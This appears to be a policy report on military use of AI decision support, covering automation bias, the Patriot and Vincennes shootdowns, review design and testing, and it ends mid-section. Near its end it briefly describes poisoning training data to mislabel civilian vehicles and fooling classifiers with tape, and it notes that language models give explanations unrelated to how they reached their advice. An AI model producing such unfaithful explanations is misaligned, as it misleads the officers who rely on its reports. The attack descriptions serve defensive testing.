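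A model that predicts failure rates is much less reliable for weapons older than any in its data. Suppose its data covers missiles up to 15 years old, and the failure rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a year, reaching 3% at 15 years. Extending that trend gives 5% at 25 years. But if a seal starts to perish at 18 years and adds a further three points a year, the failure rate at 25 years will be 26%. The two patterns are identical up to 15 years, so more data on missiles in that age range would not show which one is correct.

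Storage causes the same difficulty. A common rule of thumb is that chemical reactions run about twice as fast for every 10°C rise in temperature, so five years at 35°C may age a propellant as much as ten years at 25°C. A model trained on missiles from cool depots may therefore underestimate how much the propellant has aged in a missile stored somewhere hotter. Missiles that were sent to the Middle East in 2026 and returned unused have been exposed to heat and vibration that may be rare in the training records.

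Laboratories can heat parts in ovens to imitate long storage, but high heat may cause damage that never happens in a depot, or fail to reproduce damage from damp. The safest way to use a model is to have it flag every weapon whose age or storage history falls outside its data, so that managers can test a few of those each year.

### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so it can't check its nuclear weapons by detonating some of them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, oversees three laboratories that assess the weapons in other ways: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Each year, staff take some weapons apart and inspect them. Scientists also run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and compare computer simulations with records of more than 1,000 past US tests.

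Machine learning can speed up the simulations. Scientists train a model, called an emulator, on completed simulations so that it can estimate the results of new ones almost instantly. If one full simulation takes a day, 10,000 variations would take about 27 years on the same machine. An emulator trained on 200 of them could estimate the rest in minutes. Scientists could also use it to find which uncertain quantities most affect the results, then study those with the full simulation.

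The laboratories also see a use for AI in inspection, where image models can mark possible flaws in scans of parts for an inspector to examine. Language models can help staff search decades of technical reports, which becomes more important as the people who took part in explosive tests retire.

AI companies now supply some of the models. In January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that scientists from all three laboratories can use. It said the work would include nuclear security and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review the uses. That July, Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to its staff of about 10,000. In December 2025, the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations, including both companies, as part of its Genesis Mission for AI in science. In 2026, President Trump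 ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The announcements do not show how much the models contribute to weapons assessments.

### The laboratories' case and the problem of validation

The laboratories argue that AI lets them examine more possible problems, find them earlier and estimate their uncertainty better. That could also strengthen the case for continuing without explosive tests. Their best public example comes from fusion research. In December 2022, a Livermore experiment achieved ignition, meaning that the fusion reaction released more energy than the lasers delivered. Beforehand, researchers had combined simulations, earlier experiments and machine learning to estimate the chance of ignition at more than 70%.

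This prediction was made before anyone knew the result. But a single success is weak evidence that 70% was the right figure, since a model that gave 50% would have seemed acceptable too. Fusion researchers can run another experiment, but weapons scientists can't check an assessment with a full explosive test.

Scientists can check an emulator by running the full simulation for a few new cases. Close agreement shows only that the emulator reproduces the simulation, including any errors in it. To check against reality, scientists can use the old tests and the newer partial experiments. They can withhold some old results from a model and see whether it predicts them, but this check is weaker if they used those results to adjust the simulation that trained it. The old tests also mostly involved weapons much younger than those in today's stockpile, so the limits on models of missile ageing apply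 here too.

A language model used to search records may summarise a report correctly but miss a later correction, so staff need to read the original documents behind any answer that affects an assessment. Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's work, and that review is less useful if both rely on the same model.

Under federal law, the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command each assess every year whether the weapons are safe and reliable. The directors must also say whether an explosive test is needed to resolve any problem, and must have teams of experts challenge their assessments. The secretaries of energy and defence send the results, with their own conclusions, to the president, who forwards them to Congress. A director who signs an assessment is responsible for it even if AI contributed, and so needs to know which of its conclusions would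 change if the AI results were wrong.

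## Recognising and measuring over-reliance

An officer can approve a recommendation without judging it, and the log will look the same as if they had checked every detail. Officials who examined the Minab strike said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven. Testing such a claim requires a definition of over-reliance and a way to measure it. Two older air-defence disasters and a few experiments help with both, though none involved a system like Maven.

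### Following too readily and rejecting too readily

Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an officer orders a strike on a farm truck because the software labelled it a launcher. If the officer overlooks a real launcher because the software gave no alert, that is an error of omission. The staff at Minab may have made both kinds of error, since they acted on a wrong label and some expected a warning that never came.

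The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an automated recommendation that should have been followed. Reliance is calibrated when it matches how accurate the system is in the case at hand. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time over open desert and 70% over a hazy city. An officer who trusts it equally in both places relies on it too much in the city, too little in the desert, or both.

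A wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, the officer alone is right 80% of the time, and nothing about the case looks unusual. The officer should follow the software, and will still be wrong one time in 20. To call an error automation bias, an investigator has to show that the officer had a reason to doubt the advice, or could have found one in the time available.

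### Personal bias and orders to trust

Sometimes senior officers place too much trust in software and set procedures that require crews to follow it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) attributes the resulting errors to those officers rather than to the operator's own bias. Retraining the operator would not change the procedures.

Comparing people who do the same job can help to show whether over-reliance comes from the individual or from the working conditions. If one officer accepts nearly every wrong recommendation while colleagues catch half of them, the problem probably lies with that officer. If nobody catches them, the investigator should look at the orders, the training, the time allowed and what the screen shows.

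The US Army and Navy took opposite approaches to their air-defence systems that can fire automatically, Patriot and Aegis. According to the 2024 paper by Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while the Navy had several sailors work on identifying each aircraft and warned them that equipment might malfunction. Both services still shot down aircraft they should not have.

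### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The UK Ministry of Defence says the crew sent an electronic query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

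The crew had little other information to rely on. It was newly trained and had less than a minute to decide, according to FlightGlobal, and vital parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf. It could reach its headquarters only by radio through another battery, Brookings reports. A British ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) listed three contributory factors: the Tornado's IFF had failed, Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were broad, and the rules of engagement didn't protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working.

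Commanders then had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who studied both shootdowns, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed. Radar interference created a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

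Brookings cites a different account, from the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the operator approved the system's recommendation to fire without independently examining the evidence. That would be automation bias in the strict sense. In Hawley's account, nobody approved the shot, and the officer's mistake was forgetting, or never knowing, which mode the batteries were in.

The US Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, two out of 11, hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were against real ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of those as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Crews therefore had good reason to trust the system against ballistic missiles, but they could infer little from that record about how it would treat friendly aircraft, which vastly outnumbered the missiles.

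The board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and had them work in a largely automatic mode, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. Hawley traces this trust to the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army became complacent and cut its crews' training and experience. He had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had failed to stop the second missile, but Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His argument is strongest for the crew that shot down the Tornado, who followed the rules and had almost no independent information.

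The Patriot shootdowns show that a person at the controls may add very little protection. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that conclusion does not depend on how the software classifies targets. The comparison with current AI is limited, however, and the shootdowns can't show how often Maven's users accept wrong labels. Patriot classified targets by criteria people had written, whereas Maven's image models learn from labelled examples. Patriot crews also had only seconds to decide, while staff preparing a target list usually have longer.

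### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and fighters. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft.

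The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found two main errors in what the captain heard. The first was the aircraft's identity. An operator's IFF equipment picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. The signal probably came from another aircraft, perhaps one on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment kept querying the area around the airfield unless the operator redirected it by hand. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 identification.

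The other error concerned altitude. The sailor who passed on tracking information repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his console would have shown it climbing steadily. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same data in front of him and relayed the report without looking. The captain's large display couldn't show altitude in real time. When the captain fired, the airliner was nine miles away and above 13,000 feet.

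Medical specialists who joined the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are certain that an attack is coming may reject information that doesn't fit and misperceive the rest. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but it is unclear whether they reached that view independently. A second-hand account, Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, offers another explanation. In this version, the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet that was descending, so when the captain asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

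The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it would have settled the issue, given the many other signs of an attack and the little time remaining.

Researchers often use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. But Crowe wrote in his 1988 review that the sensor data were accurate and that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft. The crew therefore had correct altitude data but no automated identification to reject. It also isn't clear that anyone distrusted the system, since the air-threat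 adviser said he relied on his colleagues' reports and had no reason to doubt them.

The Vincennes case is better evidence that people under stress can misread or overlook correct data. A current system might have combined the climb, the route and the IFF code into a warning that the aircraft was probably an airliner, but the case doesn't show whether a frightened crew would have believed it.

### Experiments with the public and with cadets

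Experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice, which accident inquiries can't, because the researchers know when the advice is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary.

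After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, received advice in most rounds, and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomised whether the advice was right or wrong.

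People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Staff who have had only a short introduction to a new tool may therefore be at particular risk. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the study's questions about AI correctly, so a high score for knowledge and experience mostly reflected having used AI or heard about it.

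Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| Result | Cadets | Matched public | Share of which rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
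| Switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | All easier rounds with AI advice |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds in which the AI advice was wrong |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | All easier rounds with AI advice |

The first two rows describe the same behaviour with different denominators. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%). The advice was wrong in about half of those rounds, so cadets switched in about 7.8% of the rounds with wrong advice (20 of 258), close to the adjusted 8.3%. The higher figures are more useful to an officer who wants to know how often people switch to wrong advice when they receive it.

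The third row probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice. Correct advice came in only about 258 of the cadets' rounds, so the 229 "rejections" would mean cadets rejected it 89% of the time. The paper counts people as following advice only if they switched to it. In many of the 229 rounds, the cadets had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, we can't rely on the paper's conclusion that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

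The cadets' lower rate of switching to wrong advice is more secure, but its cause is uncertain. During practice, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing, so the public had good reason to take advice. The difference in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and background in AI, so skill may not explain all of it. Military training could explain the rest, though the researchers say they can't prove it. Also, the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed it.

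Cadets also switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested, against 4.6% when it was not. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration, and it would be if the description were true, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other. An organisation that exaggerates how well it has tested a system could therefore mislead careful officers more than careless ones.

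Matching pictures of aircraft for a few minutes is much simpler than judging a target from several kinds of intelligence, and mistakes in the experiment had no consequences. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because people who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

There is little other experimental evidence about military users. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct test of automation bias in a military population. They also cite work from 2024 and 2025 by Paul Lushenko, some of it with Robert Sparrow, in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views on how to use and oversee it. Neither these attitudes nor the published results of the Air Force's more realistic DASH experiments show whether military users would catch a wrong recommendation.

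### When a person makes the result worse

For a task with only two possible answers, such as friend or enemy, three numbers determine how well a person and a program do together. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, a the rate at which the person rejects right recommendations, and b the rate at which the person accepts wrong ones. The final answer is right when the person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice:

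final accuracy = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, and an officer rejects 10% of its right recommendations and accepts 80% of its wrong ones. Of 1,000 recommendations, the officer accepts 810 of the 900 right ones and rejects 20 of the 100 wrong ones. That makes 830 right answers, or 83%, which is worse than the software alone. A more discerning officer, who rejects only 2% of right recommendations and accepts half of the wrong ones, gets 882 + 50 = 932 right, or 93%.

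A reviewer improves on the software only if they reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. If the software is right 90% of the time, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the reviewer must reject wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate they reject right ones. The discerning officer rejects 50% of wrong recommendations and 2% of right ones, a ratio of 25, while the other officer rejects 20% and 10%, a ratio of only 2.

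When a task has more than two possible answers, someone who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer, as a staff officer does after rejecting a bad route. If the replacement route is right only half the time, the discerning officer's accuracy falls from 93% to 91%.

The formula also weights all mistakes equally. If wrongly rejecting a target only causes a delay, but wrongly accepting one destroys a school, a commander may prefer a reviewer who stops more bad strikes even if that reviewer lowers overall accuracy.

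### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Commanders can easily count the recommendations their staff approve, but they can't tell from that number alone whether anyone is checking them. The table is for hypothetical software that is right 90% of the time.

| Reviewer | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Approval rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
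| Never makes a mistake | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 10% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| The first officer above | 10% | 80% | 89% | 83% |
| The discerning officer | 2% | 50% | 93% | 93% |

The perfect reviewer and the random reviewer both approve 90% of recommendations. The discerning officer approves more recommendations than the first officer and is right more often. An order to reject at least 10% of recommendations would therefore not improve decisions, and staff could satisfy it by rejecting cases at random.

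### What a unit should record

To estimate p, a and b, a unit has to know which recommendations were right, and then count acceptances and rejections separately for right and wrong advice. Its log should include:

- the recommendation, the version of the software and any confidence score on the screen
- the person's own answer before seeing the recommendation, for at least a random sample of cases
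- the final decision, how long it took and which evidence the person opened
- what turned out to be true, and how the unit found out.

A record of each person's answer before they saw the software's advice would have resolved the doubt about the West Point figures. If an officer has already written "enemy" and the software gives the same answer, the advice didn't change the officer's answer. If the officer wrote "friend" and then switched to the software's answer, the log shows reliance, and the later check shows whether it was justified.

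Rejected recommendations are the hardest to verify. A strike produces images and reports, but analysts may never look again at a building that an officer removed from the target list. A unit that checks only accepted recommendations can't tell good rejections from algorithm aversion, so it should follow up a random sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations. The people checking the sample should not know what the software recommended, or they may repeat the original reviewer's mistake.

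Estimating b, the share of wrong recommendations that an officer accepts, takes many cases because only the wrong recommendations count towards it. If the software is right 99% of the time, 1,000 recommendations include about ten wrong ones. An officer who accepts seven of those ten could have a true rate from about 35% to 93%. To get enough cases, units may have to combine their records or plant wrong recommendations in exercises.

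Errors of omission need a separate check because a missed target never appears in a log of recommendations. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, the classifier left 9,410 unflagged, and only five of those were military. A random sample of 500 unflagged objects would have about a 76% chance of containing none of the five. To measure missed targets, a unit therefore needs either very large samples or exercises in which it knows where every target is.

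### Whether people lose the skill to check

Reviewers need some skill of their own to recognise bad advice. Hawley argues that people who stop doing a task by hand are slower to notice problems and regain control, and gradually lose basic proficiency.

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army reported in a briefing that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). But the loss may have had more to do with training than with automation, because the Army had chosen to concentrate on missiles and had also put less experienced people in the crews.

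Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, is a similar case from civil aviation. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, despite a stall warning. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report concerns that Airbus's automatic protections had eroded pilots' skills. They also describe so many alerts that the crew found it very hard to understand what was happening. They note that automation has made flying much safer overall.

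Both cases fit the theory, but neither includes measurements of the same people before and after they began to rely on automation. A headquarters could collect these by having staff do some tasks without the software every few months and comparing their speed and accuracy with their first results. It would also need a comparison group that uses the software less, since people's performance can change for other reasons.

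Some skills are safe to lose. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. A targeting staff can forget how to copy coordinates between old databases without much harm, but if its analysts forget how to tell a launcher from a water tanker, b will rise even though the software has not changed.

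### Why a more accurate system's errors are harder to catch

People often catch a smaller share of errors when the software makes fewer of them. A 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

One reason is boredom. The general in charge of Patriot training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Another is lack of practice at spotting errors. An officer who reviews 50 recommendations a day sees about five wrong ones if the software is right 90% of the time, but only one every two days if it is right 99% of the time. The remaining errors may also be the most convincing.

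Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose an officer and a software system disagree, and their errors are independent. If both are right 90% of the time, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the officer is right 90% of the time and the software 99%, the officer will be right in only about one disagreement in 12. Overruling the software on instinct would usually be a mistake, but following it would still carry about a one-in-12 chance of hitting the wrong building, which is ample reason to look for more evidence.

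More accurate software can reduce the total number of errors that officers accept, even if they catch a smaller share of them. If the software is right 90% of the time and officers accept half of its wrong recommendations, they accept 50 errors in every 1,000 recommendations. If it improves to 99% and officers become so trusting that they accept 90% of the wrong ones, they accept nine.

The discerning officer from the earlier example would lower the better software's accuracy from 99% to 97.5%. Of 1,000 recommendations, the officer would catch five of the ten wrong ones but reject about 20 right ones. The review would still be worthwhile if acting on a wrong recommendation did more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a condition an air strike would easily meet.

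The danger is greater when conditions change and the software becomes less accurate. If accuracy fell to 80% in a new war, officers who had learned to accept 90% of wrong recommendations would let through 180 errors in every 1,000 recommendations, while officers who still caught half would let through 100. A unit can notice the drop only if it keeps checking whether recommendations are correct, even in months when nearly all of them are.

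## Designing, testing and monitoring the decision step

Units can reduce over-reliance on software before anyone sees a recommendation by limiting it to jobs on which it has passed tests and planning how people will check its output. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for this, in which commanders consider whether it is clear what the system is for, whether the data support its conclusions, and what its users and the software can do together. The framework draws on earlier research and a survey of mostly American products, whose inner workings the researchers did not know in detail. Nobody has measured whether units that follow it make fewer mistakes.

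### Deciding what the software is for

Predictions based on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, are more reliable than predictions of what people will do. Even weather forecasts, which draw on good physics and huge amounts of data, are reliable only about a week ahead. Some uncertainty about an enemy will remain however much data a headquarters collects, just as a thousand flips can show that a coin is fair but not how it will land next.

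The right use also depends on the user. A language model that summarises reports may suit a trained intelligence officer, but Probasco and colleagues think it irresponsible to give the same tool to a senior commander who lacks the background to notice an omission or an invented fact. This mistake is easy to make with chatbots because they seem able to answer anything.

The unit should therefore write down what each tool may do. For software that drafts ammunition orders, the statement might be:

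- *Job*: draft shell orders for the brigade's 12 batteries, up to 72 hours ahead.
- *User*: a supply officer who has passed the unit's exam.
- *Conditions*: every battery has reported its stock within the last 12 hours.
- *Not for*: deciding which battery goes short when there aren't enough shells.

Officers can check the conditions before they open the tool, and the last line leaves a commander's decision with the commander.

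Commanders should also be able to withdraw permission when conditions change. The Navy similarly restricts its Phalanx close-in weapon system, a gun that defends ships against missiles. The gun can fire by itself, but crews may switch on that setting only under strict conditions and by a set procedure.

### Testing on the cases that matter

Testers should report results for each condition separately, because a high average can hide poor results in the conditions a unit will face. Suppose a classifier gets 98% of 900 clear test images right, but only 60% of 100 hazy ones. Its average accuracy is about 94%. In a month when half the images are hazy, its accuracy will drop to 79%, although the software hasn't changed.

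Rare cases need their own test because a random sample contains hardly any of them. If one site in 500 is a school on a former military base, 1,000 random sites will include about two. Testers could instead collect 59 such sites. If the software handled all 59 correctly, testers could claim with 95% confidence, as with stored missiles, that it handles at least 95% of such sites correctly.

Testers should also blur images and delay or delete reports to find out when the software starts to fail and whether it warns anyone. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that a classifier trained on sharp images may do badly if only coarse ones are available in combat. Maven had a related problem early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its image models had been trained mainly on Middle Eastern scenes and were of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until the developers added local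 satellite images, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group.

An enemy may poison the training data by tampering with examples so that the model learns, for instance, to label civilian vehicles as military. An enemy can also alter the object itself. Researchers have shown that a few pieces of tape can make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that operators cannot detect poisoning in real time. That may be true of one label on a screen, but testers who compare many labels with independently checked images should notice a consistent error. An error that appears only when a vehicle carries a particular mark is much harder to find, because ordinary test images won't contain the mark. A separate team should therefore test the software by deliberately trying to fool it.

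Finally, the people who will use the software have to take part in the test, because testing the software alone can't reveal a wrong assumption about its users. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable, and assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in a certain way if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. US investigators found that on the three flights where this happened, the pilots responded differently from what Boeing had assumed. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Kahn and colleagues add that Boeing had not explained the new software well to pilots.

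### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Outside testers are useful because developers and the officials who chose their product both want it to pass. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation more than 40 years ago because of concerns that the services weren't testing their weapons adequately. In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office previously had 82 civilians and 12 service members, so the order cut civilian positions by almost two thirds.

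Hegseth also ended all the office's contractor support. The office was evaluating more than 230 weapon systems, CBS News reported, or about 2.4 for each member of staff. After the staff cuts, each would have about five. Hegseth expected to save over $300 million a year, about four fifths of the roughly $377 million the office cost to run. Halving the staff could hardly save that amount, so much of the saving probably comes from ending the contractor support.

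Hegseth wrote in the memo that the cuts to the Pentagon's test office removed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (quoted in Military Times, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren replied in a letter that the cuts would lead to service members' deaths (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). In October, she and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" and said they put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office*, 2025).

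Former officials gave Defense One a milder forecast, saying that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. The services still run their own tests, but for decision-support software, an outside tester can mainly offer a good second opinion. For example, a service may report 94% accuracy in good faith without noticing that nearly all its test images were clear.

### The Army's security warning

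Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's new platform for sharing maps, messages and plans between headquarters and soldiers. Anduril leads the work, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

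According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, any authorised user of the Army's NGC2 prototype could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws awaiting assessment. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

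The missing log is a problem for security, and it also prevents a unit from measuring over-reliance, because nobody can tell whether an officer opened the evidence behind a recommendation.

Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that the company had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and fixing flaws. He said the Army had resolved most of them within days or weeks but one application still needed work, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*.

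Officials told Axios that, by August 2026, every application had to pass code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers could use it (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). During a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically cut it off while staff investigated. These measures are improvements if they work as described, though the evidence comes from the Army and its contractors. To the Army's credit, its own official found the flaws while NGC2 was still a prototype.

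The Army now calls NGC2 ready to scale. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, one official argues that the greater risk is moving too slowly. That may be right for a map showing where friendly units are, which troops told DefenseScoop (2026) they found useful, but it is a weaker argument for skipping tests on software that recommends what to attack.

### Designing the review

Suppose an officer reviews 60 recommendations a day and spends two minutes on each, or two hours in all. The table compares five ways to improve the review, with illustrative figures for the extra time each would take.

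| Design | Extra time a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The officer answers before seeing the advice | 2 hours for all 60, or 24 minutes for a random 12 | People can still switch to wrong advice |
| The screen shows how uncertain the advice is | About 5 minutes | Software can be confident and wrong |
| Each source is one click away | 30 minutes, if the officer opens half of them for a minute each | People may not look |
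| A second officer reviews independently | 2 hours of the second officer's time, plus time to settle disagreements | Both may rely on the same bad record |
| The screen blocks approval for 90 seconds | None for this officer, or 70 minutes for one who spends 20 seconds on each | People can wait without checking |

The military experiments and accidents described earlier are relevant to most of these designs, but none of the experiments compared the designs directly. In the aircraft-recognition experiments, all participants answered before seeing the advice. Some still switched to wrong advice, so answering first doesn't remove over-reliance. The experiments can't show how much answering first reduces over-reliance, because nobody saw the advice first.

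An officer may not know what to do with a confidence score of "0.83", even when someone has checked such scores against real results. A specific reason for doubt, such as "image seven years old" or "two sources disagree", shows the officer what to check.

Linking to sources makes checking quicker for people who already intend to check. At Minab, a link to the analyst's 2019 note might have led someone to look again at the site. But the air-threat adviser on the Vincennes didn't even check the altitude on his own screen.

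A second reviewer can stop more errors but will also reject more good recommendations. The discerning officer from the previous section accepts half of all wrong recommendations and rejects 2% of right ones. If the software is right 90% of the time, that officer lets through 50 errors in every 1,000 recommendations and rejects 18 good ones. If an equally good officer is added and either can block a recommendation, 25 errors get through and 36 good recommendations are rejected. These figures hold only if neither officer sees the other's answer. If the second officer sees the first one's approval and half the time approves without checking, about 38 errors get through.

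Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. The group cites research, including a laboratory study of automated driving, to argue that people grasp very little of a situation in under three seconds and gain little more after about seven. Five seconds would be far too short for checking a target file, which may contain years of intelligence. A headquarters should set its own minimum for that task by timing careful officers as they do it.

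Using all five designs for every recommendation is impractical. Showing the age and source of each record takes so little effort that it should be standard. A second reviewer makes more sense for a strike on a building than for a delivery of shells.

A language model may justify its advice with reasons that suit the user's expectations but played no part in producing the advice. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. An explanation is useful when the officer can check it, as with "Battery B reported 900 shells at 06:00" and a link to the report. "Battery B is the most urgent because of the pace of operations" sounds equally reasonable but adds no evidence.

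### Two ways to organise a crew

The Army and Navy took opposite approaches to Patriot and Aegis, but the equipment didn't cause the difference. On either system, people can identify each aircraft themselves, let the software identify it but decide when to fire, or let the software fire unless someone stops it. The Army trained its Patriot crews largely through rote drills, which critics later faulted. Navy sailors could still identify contacts by hand when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

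Aegis crews can also turn on some automatic functions separately. For example, they can have the software query aircraft in one area without letting it label every contact. A headquarters could introduce its own software the same way, starting with functions whose errors are easy to spot.

The Navy's approach takes more trained people and more time, and it can fail when time runs out. Sailors learned from a 1991 training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that a missing reply to an electronic query might mean faulty equipment and that they should send aircraft to look. If there was no time, they were to assume the contact was an enemy. A crew that distrusted its equipment could therefore still fire on a friendly or civilian aircraft.

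The published comparison gives no error rates per engagement, so it can't prove that either approach is safer. Patriot crews also expected ballistic missiles, which leave less time to respond than most aircraft do. The comparison does show that two services can buy much the same automation and give their people very different jobs.

### Training and certifying users

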